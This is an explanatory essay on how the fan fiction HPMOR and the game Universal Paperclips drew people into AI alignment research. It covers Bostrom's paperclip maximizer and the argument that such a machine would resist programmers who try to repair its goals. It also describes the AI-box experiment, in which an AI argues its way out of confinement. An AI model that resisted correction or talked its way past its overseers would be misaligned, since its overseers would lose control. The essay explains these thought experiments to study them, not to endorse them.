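# Fiction and browser games as unplanned routes into AI alignment research

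## The works, their authors' intentions and the field they led to

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The name also covers research on that problem, which universities, charities, government institutes and the large AI companies now do. Some of these researchers first heard of alignment through a very long Harry Potter story that its author gave away online. An on-ramp is whatever first introduces a person to a field they later work in, and people have said that a browser game about paperclips and several short stories about dangerous AI were also on-ramps to alignment research.

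Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, serialised the Harry Potter story *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) from 2010 to 2015. The designer Frank Lantz released the game *Universal Paperclips* in October 2017. Journalists have described HPMOR as a recruiting campaign, although neither work looks much like one.

### The field around 2010

When *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) began, hardly anyone did alignment research for a living. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, existed to do this research and was still called the Singularity Institute. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff studied AI as one of several dangers to humanity. In a passage on HPMOR, the blogger Scott Alexander remembers Yudkowsky as "approximately the only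 person working full-time" on the problem. Alexander was exaggerating for effect, since both institutes had other staff, but only slightly. By 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, a little over half of them on technical research.

Much of the early discussion took place on blogs. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays on reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences, which are hosted on LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. The forum's readers and writers became known as the rationalist community. They studied how to reason better, and many of them worried about AI. The wiki page *LessWrong*, which mocks the forum, says that many members shared Yudkowsky's interests in transhumanism and in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good,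 developed alongside the rationalist community and later funded much AI safety work.

A forum about clear thinking also serves as the meeting place of a technical field, partly because the early arguments about AI had almost no experiments behind them. Newcomers had to follow a chain of reasoning about machines that did not exist, and the most common mistake was to picture those machines as people.

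### Bostrom's paperclips

The best-known attempt to break the habit of attributing human motives to machines is the paperclip thought experiment in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and lists ways it would differ from earlier technology. One is that its motives need not resemble ours. A superintelligence might have the overriding goal of serving humanity and feel no urge to rebel. Its sole goal could equally well be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it might resist any attempt to change that goal with all its might.

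Bostrom came back to the example a few pages later, when he asked how things could go wrong. In his scenario, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The original is only a couple of sentences in a short conference paper. Later writers named the imagined machine the paperclip maximizer.

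Two claims that alignment researchers now treat separately sit inside the example, though Bostrom did not yet name either of them:

- **Orthogonality** is the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the paperclip machine becomes cleverer, it becomes better at making paperclips. Nothing in the extra cleverness need lead it to ask whether paperclips are worth making.
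- **Instrumental convergence** is the claim that most final goals give a reason to seek resources and to avoid being switched off. Take one machine whose only goal is paperclips and another whose only goal is proving theorems. Both do better with more computers and more electricity, and neither achieves anything once somebody has unplugged it.

Bostrom did spell out one part of the second claim. If an agent's top goal is X, and rewriting itself to want Y would make X less likely, a rational agent will not do so, because it judges the change by its current goal. Bostrom used this argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly would not deliberately make itself unfriendly. The same reasoning explains why the paperclip machine would fight off programmers who came to repair it.

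Neither claim shows that a disaster is likely. Orthogonality is about what is possible, and to get from there to a prediction one needs a further premise, namely that builders will fail to give the machine the goal they meant. Bostrom supplied it with his team of mistaken programmers. Yudkowsky's version is different. As he explained it to Wired in October 2017, the builders lose control of the goal as the system improves, and what ends up satisfying the altered goal best is some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. On this telling nobody need ever have asked for paperclips. (He was unsure who had thought of the example first. It sounded to him like something either he or Bostrom would say, and he guessed that it came from an old mailing list.)

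In his 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, since it could help counter other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### What Yudkowsky was trying to do

Fan fiction is fiction that fans of a published work write using its characters and setting, usually without pay. According to Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017), one site, FanFiction.Net, held more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories by the start of 2014, and HPMOR had more reviews than any other. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married a biochemist, and Harry already knows a lot of science when he arrives at the school for wizards as a result.

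HPMOR also encouraged a small genre, rationalist fiction, whose characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader can follow and copy. An attentive reader has a fair chance of solving the problem first, unlike in the Sherlock Holmes stories, where Holmes explains his deductions after the fact. Yudkowsky complained that other authors signal a character's intelligence by surface features, such as the number of languages the character speaks or, in films, a British accent. He wanted characters who were good at making choices and predictions.

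404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, published when Emmett Shear briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, says that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR "explicitly as a recruiting tool". The Wikipedia entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* gives a milder purpose, which was to promote the rationalist community and the skills Yudkowsky advocated on LessWrong. Alexander half-jokingly says Yudkowsky decided that writing the story was the best thing to do about AI safety.

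Yudkowsky's own explanations, at least the early ones, are more modest. In a note to readers while the serial was running, he wrote that he had started it partly because he was stuck on another book, and that his top priority was to enjoy writing again. On his fiction page, he similarly wrote that he began it "just for fun in my downtime" from a nonfiction book on rationality, unsure whether anyone would be interested. The page is undated but was probably written before 2014, since he credits the story there with 5 million hits and was counting at least 15 million page views by the start of that year. The Wikipedia entry also quotes him as saying that the plot simply came to him while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction.

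His fullest account is *Hero Licensing*, which he largely wrote in 2014 and posted in 2017. It is an imaginary conversation set in 2010 between his younger self, a sceptic called Pat Modesto and a masked stranger who is fairly obviously Yudkowsky from 2014. The younger Yudkowsky first says he is writing in his off hours to find out whether he has become slow at all writing or only at the nonfiction book. When Pat keeps pressing, he gives a larger purpose. He says that fiction conveys experiences, whereas nonfiction conveys facts. Two years of blogging had not passed on nearly enough real skill, and a story told from inside the head of someone trying to be rational might do better. Pat asks whether he thinks this eventually matters to saving the world, and he says it does, more or less.

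He also had a precedent in mind from his own childhood, when he read A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, a science fiction novel about people trained in a system of clear thinking. He took from it the idea that anyone who used such techniques ought to become formidable. He also mentions the many scientists and engineers whom Robert Heinlein's novels inspired. Since fiction had influenced him in this way, he must have had some idea of the effect it can have on clever teenagers.

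This account may not be reliable, because Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue after the story had succeeded and attributed the words to himself as he was four years earlier. He also has the stranger doubt the writing-speed explanation and tease the younger man for carefully not saying what he really hopes the story will do. One detail counts against the recruiting theory. Pat asks how many people will read the story and how much one character can affect an average reader, which are the questions any recruiter would start with, but the stranger remarks in an aside that they never crossed his mind at the time.

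The pace of the writing also fits the account of it as off-hours work. In *Author's Note 119*, a message to readers as the serial ended, Yudkowsky (2015) reported writing 365,000 words in the first nine months while working on other things. He later slowed down badly, which he blamed partly on no longer thinking of the serial as a "wacky fanfiction" for his spare time. Meanwhile, the nonfiction book stalled, and early readers found its drafts unexciting.

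But the same note contains the best evidence that the recruiting was planned. In it, Yudkowsky listed things too complicated to explain briefly, including why two years of blogging about rationality had been the best way to prepare a nonprofit for mathematical work on alignment, and why a Harry Potter fan fiction "would be a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists for that project". (The olympiad is the world championship of school mathematics.) The wording doesn't show whether he had planned this since 2010 or saw the benefit only in hindsight. Hindsight is possible because by 2014 he already knew of at least one olympiad gold medallist whom the story had led to MIRI's workshops.

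404 Media's account goes too far with the word "explicitly". When Yudkowsky explained why he had started HPMOR, he mentioned fun, his writing speed and passing on a way of thinking. He brought up recruitment five years later, in a parenthetical remark. Still, teaching and recruiting were closely related for him. If he blogged about rationality to make alignment research possible, as the 2015 note implies, then a story that taught the same lessons indirectly served the same end. HPMOR is best described as a work that he meant to teach reasoning and that also recruited people.

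By the end, Yudkowsky was certainly using the story to recruit. In *Author's Note 119*, he told readers that MIRI wanted at least one new executive and was very much looking for mathematicians. He also mentioned the $10 million that Elon Musk had just promised for research grants on improving the outcomes of AI. Ten years later, in *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky that is almost entirely about plot and character, Gretta urged fans of the story to order his forthcoming book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

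### What Lantz was trying to do

Lantz's account is simpler and seems undisputed. In an incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game, the player makes a number grow and buys ways to make it grow faster. Lantz, who directed the game design centre at New York University, told Wired that he liked clickers partly because people considered them garbage. He began *Universal Paperclips* to teach himself JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Since a clicker is about maximising some arbitrary quantity, he thought it would be funny if the player were an AI making paperclips. He expected the game to take a weekend, but it took nine months.

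The JavaScript story is incomplete, because Lantz had also been spending time on LessWrong and had read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, before he built the game. He sent Yudkowsky an early version. In an email published in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he wrote that he had been following the AI safety debate with a lot of interest and had thought it a perfect theme for a clicker. He also wanted to make something like *Kittens Game*, a sprawling clicker he loved, but smaller and more focused. The essay *2017*, on the making of the game, traces the theme to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

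Lantz deliberately took the ideas in *Universal Paperclips* straight from the field, but as far as one can tell, he did not plan for anyone to act on them. He talked to Wired about growth curves, rhythm and the pull of an arbitrary goal, and did not mention sending players on to the research. The game was apparently not meant to recruit anyone, but it did have a connection to the people who were recruiting.

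In commissioned fiction, unlike HPMOR and *Universal Paperclips*, a funder offers a prize, grant or fee for stories that will spread ideas about AI. The funder has to begin with Pat Modesto's questions about how many people will read the stories and what those readers will do next. HPMOR and *Universal Paperclips* are a poor guide to the answers, because people remember them for finding enormous audiences when most fan fiction and clicker games did not. A funder has to choose what to pay for before knowing whether it will find such an audience.

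## How Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality teaches and recruits

In J. K. Rowling's novels, Harry Potter is an orphan who learns at eleven that he is a wizard and goes to Hogwarts, a boarding school for magic. In HPMOR, Harry makes the same discovery but wants it tested. His adoptive mother, who is his aunt, says magic is real, and his adoptive father says that is absurd. Harry suggests asking the school to send someone to demonstrate it. Before the teacher, Professor McGonagall, begins, he gets both parents to agree on what the result will mean. His father can't call it a conjuring trick if she lifts him into the air without wires, and his mother can't claim that magic doesn't work in front of sceptics if she fails. Harry takes it rather calmly when McGonagall lifts his father, but when she then turns into a cat, he shouts at her for violating the conservation of energy.

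All this happens in the first two of 122 chapters. The rest covers a single school year, in which Harry befriends Hermione Granger, the best student in his class, and comes to admire the Defence teacher, Professor Quirrell, who turns out to be the murderous Lord Voldemort. According to the plot summary in the Wikipedia entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by the end Harry is planning to destroy the wizards' prison and make everyone immortal.

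### Readers who guessed along

Yudkowsky posted the story in bursts, with gaps that could last months. He warned newcomers that it wasn't at its best until around chapter 5, and that anyone who still disliked it after chapter 10 should give up. He also promised that he had left plenty of clues to its mysteries in plain sight, and the gaps gave readers time to look for them.

On 25 March 2012, when the story stood at chapter 80, LessWrong opened *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 12* (2012) because three new chapters had quickly pushed the previous thread to 1,000 comments. Hermione was on trial for attempted murder, and readers did not know how Harry would save her. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a collection of readers' forecasts, lists several guesses for chapter 81. Harry might reveal Voldemort's true identity to the court, or he might call in a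 debt that Draco Malfoy's father Lucius owed to whoever had freed him from Voldemort's mind control. Harry did call in the debt, which Lucius could hardly deny because he had made up the mind control to stay out of prison. Many of the guesses came from PredictionBook, a site where users attach a probability to a forecast and later see how often they were right. Fans of the serial were therefore practising, for fun, one of the skills that Yudkowsky's essays recommend.

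Fans also made drawings, theme music and audio recordings, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thanked them in his author's notes from the summer of 2013. He named minor characters after fan artists in return for their work. He also announced that someone named Neel Nanda had made an e-book of the first 87 chapters with the author's notes included. This is presumably the Neel Nanda who later led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models.

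### Experiments as plot

Chapters 5, 6 and 8 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* are named after published findings in psychology: "The Fundamental Attribution Error", "The Planning Fallacy" and "Positive Bias". In each, Yudkowsky puts a character in a situation where they need to know the finding.

In chapter 6, Harry is shopping with McGonagall and wants to buy a first-aid kit. She can't see why an eleven-year-old should expect to need one. He answers by describing an experiment, in a speech that the e-book service Bookmate reproduces. Researchers asked students to name the times by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish their homework, but only 13%, 19% and 45% of them finished by those times. Harry explains that people who imagine the normal course of events imagine each step going to plan. When researchers asked one group for a best-case estimate and another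 for an ordinary one, the answers were practically the same. He concludes that a sensible person prepares for something a little worse than the worst case.

The figures match those in Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Planning Fallacy*, one of the Sequences, where he credits the student experiment to the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues. The essay presents the finding as a fact about students, and in the story Harry uses it to get his kit. More than eighty chapters later, he uses the kit to try to save Hermione after a troll injures her, but she dies. A reader who remembers the shopping trip now has a strong emotional reason to remember the experiment too.

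The lesson in chapter 8 works differently, because readers can make the mistake themselves. Harry meets Hermione on the school train and sets her a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Harry has a rule in mind for sequences of three numbers, and 2, 4, 6 obeys it. Hermione may propose other sequences, and he will say whether each obeys the rule, until she feels ready to name it. She forms an idea, proposes sequences that fit it, hears "yes" every time, and announces the wrong rule. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. She could have found it by proposing a sequence that her idea ruled out, such as 1, 2, 10, and getting a "yes". Most of Wason's subjects made the same mistake. Most readers probably do too, at least for a moment, since Yudkowsky shows them Hermione's guesses before he gives the answer.

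Harry's own favourite theory also fails when he and Hermione later run experiments on spells. He thought the silly words of an incantation couldn't really matter, and the results quickly show that they do.

Yudkowsky put another lesson into the layout of the page. In chapter 88, Harry learns that a troll is loose in the school and that Hermione is missing, and the word "Tick" keeps interrupting his thoughts. Yudkowsky explained in a note that each tick follows a thought that was predictably not going to help with the emergency. Readers who work this out can go back and count the seconds Harry wastes.

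### The Final Exam

Yudkowsky turned the guessing into a formal test in chapter 113. Voldemort has Harry in a graveyard, naked and holding only his wand, in front of 36 armed followers known as Death Eaters. Under the heading of a final exam, Yudkowsky gave his readers 60 hours to find a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If somebody posted a workable answer before 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 3 March 2015, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise readers would get what he called a "shorter and sadder ending". He closed off the easy exits:

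- Harry had to succeed by his own efforts, since everyone who might have come to help thought he was at a sports match.
- He could use only abilities that he had already shown in the story.
- If he raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, the Death Eaters would fire at once. Nobody can lie in Parseltongue.
- He could not rely on a future self to bring him his Time-Turner, a device for travelling back a few hours.
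- Talking to Voldemort could not make him good.

Dozens of proposals appeared on LessWrong alone. Several readers wanted Harry to buy time by offering to teach Voldemort a charm he didn't know. Another suggested that Harry warn, truthfully, that nobody could be sure what his death would do to the magic that kept Voldemort alive. A more pedantic proposal was to hiss "if you kill me, the world will end", which is true in formal logic because the world will end some day regardless. Somebody replied that Voldemort would give Harry five seconds to explain how. Yudkowsky had asked people who weren't already following the online discussion to try the exam alone. At least one reader urged everybody to pool their ideas instead, citing a project in which 27 people had solved a hard mathematical problem in 37 days by writing comments on a blog.

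Readers already had two clues to Harry's escape. The first was his ability to transform part of an object, which he learned by persuading himself that the boundaries between objects exist in people's minds and not in physics. Other wizards in HPMOR can transform only whole objects. Harry uses the skill to grow an almost invisible thread from the tip of his wand, loops it around the Death Eaters' necks and pulls it tight. The second clue was the first line of chapter 1, which describes a tiny fragment of silver in the moonlight and black robes falling. One reader quoted that line during the exam and guessed that Harry would make a cutting filament.

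Solving the exam required rereading, listing many ideas and being willing to let strangers refute them, all useful habits in research. It is less clear that the answer itself teaches anything useful. Harry wins in about a minute with a single clever trick. A commenter under Gretta's 2025 interview contrasted this with a story in which an ordinary man kills a thousand-year-old vampire by preparing one attack after another until something works. The commenter argued that the vampire story shows how much labour a difficult thing takes, a lesson people can apply in real life.

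Other readers thought that Yudkowsky had cheated in setting up the exam. He told Gretta that he had made Harry's opponents stronger rather than give Harry artificial weaknesses, so readers were used to a Voldemort who didn't blunder. But Voldemort let Harry keep a wand while holding him prisoner. In one LessWrong thread on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a reader complained that mistakes so bad "verge on character derailment". The plot did include an excuse, which was that Harry needed the wand to take a magical oath.

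### Alignment without the AI

That oath is one of several places where readers who know the alignment literature will recognise a problem from it. Yudkowsky deliberately put almost nothing about AI in HPMOR. In another LessWrong thread titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a commenter who referred to "my readers", and so was evidently Yudkowsky, explained that he had deleted a mention of FAI ("friendly AI", the older name for aligned AI) from someone's post. He felt strongly about keeping it out of the story, and added that if the community couldn't stop talking about it even while discussing Harry Potter, "we may have a problem".

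Yudkowsky put some alignment ideas into the story under other names. Voldemort has heard a prophecy that Harry will tear apart the stars and end the world. He plans to kill Harry, but in case that fails, he first makes him take an Unbreakable Vow, an oath that nobody can physically violate. Voldemort therefore has to write a rule for an agent who may become far more powerful than he is. A ban on destroying the world would still let Harry take risks with it, so the vow forbids those too. But following the vow might itself cause the disaster, so it needs an exception. Harry might misuse that exception, so he may invoke it only if Hermione honestly agrees.

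Alignment researchers run into the same regress when they try to write safe instructions for a machine. For this reason, one reader refused to take the exam. The reader argued that the vow's values had replaced Harry's own, and that a clever being that did whatever it took to make the end of the world less likely would probably end up causing it.

In Rowling's books, a magic mirror shows people their heart's desire, as its inscription says when read backwards. Yudkowsky changed the inscription to say that the mirror shows the viewer's "coherent extrapolated volition". He had coined this phrase in 2004 for his proposal that an advanced AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Voldemort tries to get something hidden in the mirror by bewitching himself into believing that he is Dumbledore, the headmaster. Anyone can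 enjoy the scene as an adventure, but readers who know the proposal also see a villain trying to fool a device that reads his true goals.

The exam resembles the AI-box experiment, an exercise that Yudkowsky made famous on mailing lists. Two people chat by text, one playing an AI locked inside a computer and the other the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. In the exam, Harry is in the AI's position and must talk or think his way free, and Voldemort is the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky plainly had the experiment in mind when he wrote the exam rules. His example of an unacceptable answer was a reader saying that Harry should persuade Voldemort "to let him out of the box" without being able to say how. One entrant argued for leaving Harry in the box, and said that seeing everyone else try to free him had been a lesson in what it feels like to be an FAI (Friendly AI) researcher.

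Most readers who noticed the AI parallels in the vow and the mirror already knew the arguments about AI. Other readers saw both as just parts of the story. A newcomer could finish all 660,000 words of HPMOR without learning that alignment was a field, so the book depended on whatever surrounded the chapters to lead readers into it.

### The way out of the book

Above chapter 1, Yudkowsky linked to a page on how to learn everything that Harry knows and to job openings at "a related nonprofit". The same list included fan art, translations and a keyword for finding other readers on a dating site.

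The page on Harry's knowledge pointed readers to Yudkowsky's essays, which are now collected and edited as *Rationality: A-Z*. LessWrong presents the collection as an introduction to the ideas behind the forum, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and much of effective altruism. CFAR is a Californian charity that runs workshops on reasoning.

Yudkowsky constantly mentioned CFAR in his author's notes. With chapter 94, he advertised three of its workshops, a newsletter, a cheaper one-day course that might come to a reader's city, and a scheme to give paperbacks of the early chapters to gifted teenagers. In HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013), he asked for donations to CFAR and told readers it was looking for a director of operations. The story also used material taught at CFAR. In the notes to chapter 87, preserved in HPMOR's *Progress Report, May 1st, 2013* (2013), he credited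 an idea in the chapter to Andrew Critch, who had developed it for a psychology course for mathematicians at Berkeley and then turned it into part of a CFAR workshop. Critch later became an alignment researcher.

Yudkowsky mentioned MIRI more casually at first. In July 2013 he warned that new chapters might be late because he would be at a week-long MIRI workshop on mathematics, so readers learned that such workshops took place. A few weeks earlier he had asked any economists among them to look at his paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", on how fast a self-improving AI might grow, and warned that it was nonfiction. A year later, in *Progress Report, Jun 2014*, Yudkowsky (2014) invited readers who had been "dying to have something like a MIRI technical workshop" to hold one with their friends, sponsored by MIRI, and work on the institute's open problems.

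MIRI was also helping to pay for the story by then. In the chapter 102 notes in HPMOR's *Progress Report, Nov 2014* (2014), Yudkowsky thanked an anonymous sponsor and MIRI, which had decided the book was a wise use of his time. A small charity with a hard technical problem to solve would have been unlikely to give up its best-known researcher for months just to entertain readers.

Each step required more of a reader than the last. The story was free and funny, the essays ran to several hundred, and a workshop meant days away from home and had a limited number of seats. Many readers may well have stopped at the essays. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in an October 2010 post also called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, wrote that he had liked one of Yudkowsky's pieces on probability and tried to read more, but found them "insufficiently entertaining". Then, at home sick, he read ten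 chapters of HPMOR in a day and enjoyed them greatly, even though he could tell that the author was preaching. This is only one case, but it suggests that the story could reach people who had given up on the essays, and that some of them would give up again when the links led them back.

Readers who attended a CFAR workshop may have expected to come out thinking like Harry. CFAR warns against this in the introduction to its handbook, saying that neither the handbook nor the workshop was ever meant as straightforward instructions for becoming more rational.

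### Imitators and critics

Some readers wrote stories of their own. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, mentions a collection of 96 fan fictions based on HPMOR. One of the better known, *Following the Phoenix*, branches off at Hermione's trial and gives the book another ending. Yudkowsky later co-wrote *Project Lawful*, an even longer story told in forum posts. Its main character, a man from a society that teaches everyone decision theory, wakes up in a country ruled by devils. Alexander Wales's *The Metropolitan Man* is closer to the alignment problem than most of HPMOR. In it, Lex Luthor, Superman's traditional enemy, decides that an alien of unlimited power is too dangerous to leave alone, however kind he seems.

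Wales is also one of HPMOR's more respected critics. He objected that its main plot doesn't begin until late in the book. Friedman (2026), in *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie About A Serial Killer*, grants that the book has real flaws but thinks Wales has misread its structure. Friedman sees a single plot running from almost the first chapters. He describes it in four ways, including as a tale about being careful what you wish for and as a long siege of Harry's soul by a murderer who is also his favourite teacher. This reading is persuasive about Harry and Quirrell, but it doesn't help readers who had come for a different story.

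Many readers had come for the science. In the discussion of *Final chapter Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a reader who otherwise liked the book said the question of how magic works had first excited him, and he regretted that Harry never answers it. TV Tropes lists Harry's search for the answer under "Aborted Arc".

The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 was much harsher in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, giving the book 1.5 stars out of 5, though he admired some of its reworkings of Rowling's magic. He thought the science teaching unreliable and the hero passive, and called Harry's method "Aristotelian", meaning that Harry settles questions by thinking when he should run an experiment. These criticisms are partly right. Yudkowsky promised in chapter 1 that all the science was real, yet he had to tell readers of chapter 87 that Critch's idea was unpublished,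 and the thread in the graveyard depends on a philosophical insight. But Harry does run experiments, including the test of McGonagall's magic and the one that disproves his theory of spells, and his predictions are wrong as often as they are right.

Readers also argued over Hermione's death. Some saw it as "fridging", killing a female character to give the male hero a motive. Yudkowsky replied at length but conceded that a text has failed if its author needs to explain it. In his interview with Gretta, he said he had written Hermione as a deconstruction of the "Mary Sue", fan fiction's name for an impossibly perfect heroine. She has all the usual traits, since she beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding and even returns from the dead, but he thought most readers had probably not noticed. Critics had complained less about her talents than about how little she got to do with them.

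People who object to the book on moral grounds mostly object to Harry, who is arrogant, manipulates his friends and assumes that saving the world is up to him. *HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality* is a podcast about Anthea's attempt to understand the book. Her reading list for the first episode includes a series on the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community and that prosecutors have linked to several killings.

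Yudkowsky answers complaints about Harry by saying that he often made him wrong on purpose. He warned at the start that not everything the hero does is a lesson in wisdom, and after one disastrous talk with Hermione he told readers that they must have known Harry would make a mess of it. He has described Harry to Gretta as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off". But readers share Harry's thoughts for most of the book, and he turns out to be right about the danger when the adults around him are not, so a clever teenager could easily miss the warning and copy his confidence.

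## Heroic responsibility and the researchers it attracted

Some of Harry's confidence comes from an idea about duty that he explains to Hermione in chapter 75. She and several other girls have been fighting school bullies, and Harry has intervened with a dramatic scheme. Hermione says that in his place she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her take care of it. Harry replies that this is only what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do.

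LessWrong's wiki page *Heroic Responsibility* quotes Harry's speech to Hermione. He says heroic responsibility means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Telling McGonagall doesn't make McGonagall responsible for the result, and Hermione can't excuse herself by saying that she followed the rules, that somebody else was in charge or that she tried her best. He tells her that her job is finished only when she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls permanently.

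Yudkowsky seems to have meant all or most of this speech, though he often made Harry wrong on purpose. In 2008 he had published essays such as "Shut up and do the impossible!", which LessWrong lists beside the chapter. In August 2012 he recommended a Reddit discussion of heroic responsibility to the forum and was delighted with the comments.

### Fault, legal duty and diligence

Harry is talking about how Hermione should choose her next action, although his word "fault" makes this sound like a theory of blame, and many readers have taken it as one. Blame is a judgement on what somebody has already done, and Harry doesn't deny that the bully who hurt Hannah, one of the girls, is to blame. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, written for an audio version of the book, quotes a reader who said responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". A commenter on LessWrong drew the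 same distinction but thought Harry had blurred it. In the commenter's view, Harry is sensible to choose actions by their results, but he sets an impossible standard by also condemning himself whenever the results are bad.

Legal duty is much narrower than heroic responsibility. In a negligence case, a court compares what a doctor did with what a competent doctor would have done. If she met that standard, she is not liable, even if the patient died. Harry's standard has no such limit, and it applies even to people with no professional connection to the problem.

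Ordinary conscientiousness means doing one's own part thoroughly. A conscientious student would report the bullying promptly and get the names right. A hero in Harry's sense would also check a week later whether the bullying had stopped, and try something else if it hadn't.

Heroic responsibility does not forbid getting help. One critic on LessWrong proposed telling McGonagall, watching what happens, and escalating if the bullying continues, which he thought was a better plan than Harry's. A defender replied that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility. Hermione may hand over the task as long as she still checks on the outcome. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the critic had a good answer. People told to get the job done no matter what tend to assume they must do it themselves, since that is what the phrase means in most stories.

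### A problem without an owner

In 2010, a couple of small institutes studied alignment, but no ministry, company or university department had the job of making sure that very capable AI would be safe. People aren't usually blamed for neglecting a problem that is nobody's job, but under Harry's rule, whoever notices such a problem is responsible for it, including a student who worried about alignment.

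A LessWrong commenter gave an office example of heroic responsibility. An intern in a legal department notices that departments keep passing an awkward matter to one another. The chief executive is too busy to deal with it, and it is nobody else's job. The intern goes to the department heads to settle who will take it on and, if they won't listen to an intern, finds a way to let them think it was their own idea.

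The same commenter gave the historical example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a British shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that ships left for the Congo with guns and manacles and came back with rubber. Although it wasn't his job to interpret the cargo, he worked out that people there were being robbed of the rubber at gunpoint, and he made it his mission to expose the abuses.

The idea also opened alignment research to people without credentials. An eleven-year-old can take heroic responsibility, and so can a mathematics student who has never taken a course on AI. This suited a field with no degree programme and very few jobs.

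Harry's speech put a name to something some readers already felt. Harry is used to thinking that adults are useless, and clever teenagers who feel the same are an obvious audience. One LessWrong commenter guessed that the forum's members had more often had to look after themselves as children, and added that very clever people without money or power can feel like orphans because they see so many things going wrong and nobody fixing them. This is speculation, but others also trace the disposition to childhood. In the discussion of *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk to organisers of university effective altruism groups, one commenter suspected that genes or early experience mattered more than any argument. That commenter had been more driven by justice at ten than at the time of writing, or possibly than other children; either way, the drive came before the philosophy.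 The HPMOR Podcast notes similarly trace their writer's view of responsibility to his or her parents.

Some readers responded strongly to the idea. One loved HPMOR "because it believes in heroes", far more than for its science or even its rationality, and planned to catalogue every conversation in it about duty and heroism. But a reader can be moved by a speech without changing careers, and people who describe how they came to alignment rarely single out chapter 75. Heroic responsibility plausibly attracted some people to the field, though the evidence that it produced researchers is mostly indirect.

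Readers who were moved could at least turn to CFAR. The HPMOR Podcast reprinted one of Yudkowsky's appeals for the organization directly below its reflections on chapter 75.

### Sonia Joseph

Sonia Joseph's story is the fullest published account of a reader who became an AI researcher and then a critic of the people she had joined. Ellen Huet reported it in Bloomberg Businessweek in March 2023. Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts, and she told Huet that the story appealed to smart outsiders. She looked for more of Yudkowsky's writing and found his warnings about AI. Her interest in rationalism then led her to effective altruism.

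After earning a degree in neuroscience, Joseph moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2019 to work in AI research. The community that had looked large online turned out to be small and close-knit. Its members worked together, invested in each other's companies and often shared houses. At first she found this exciting. It was like arriving at a real Hogwarts, and the people around her were trying to prevent human extinction.

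She also began to hear stories of sexual misconduct by prominent men. When she asked about them, her peers treated the behaviour as a minor flaw compared with the threat from AI. She later dated an AI researcher in the community, alleged that he had committed sexual misconduct against her, and reported him to the San Francisco police. Huet did not name him. Joseph said that her allegation divided the community and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada, where she kept working in AI and tried to build a healthier research environment. Other women also made allegations in the same article.

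Joseph entered the field by the route Yudkowsky had laid out, from the story to his other writing and then to the people who took it seriously. Her account does not show that heroic responsibility in particular attracted her, but it does show one way a sense of mission can go wrong. If the survival of humanity is at stake, almost any other harm looks small, and a colleague who seems useful to the cause becomes hard to accuse. Her peers were not following Harry's rule, though. He tells Hermione that having somebody else in charge is no excuse for letting a girl get hurt, and by that standard everyone who heard the stories should have made sure somebody dealt with them.

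### One hundred people, one problem each

Most critics of heroic responsibility worry less about its goals than about what people do when they adopt it. A commenter on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* illustrated this with rough arithmetic. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The commenter also expected many of those who try to solve the whole problem to make things worse.

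The same commenter feared that people who feel responsible for everything would leave useful jobs because they couldn't see how those jobs would solve everything. The commenter also feared that they would cut corners that turn out to matter, and neglect management and maintenance because it is hard to tell a grand story about either. They might also deceive themselves about long shots. Someone might decide that a plan is worth trying with even a 1% chance of success, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%, and desperation for a solution would make the error hard to notice.

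The commenter conceded that someone with good enough judgement could, in principle, take heroic responsibility and avoid all these mistakes, and admitted to often having the mindset. But the commenter thought that real people's judgement is too poor and that they should lean towards the normal way of doing things.

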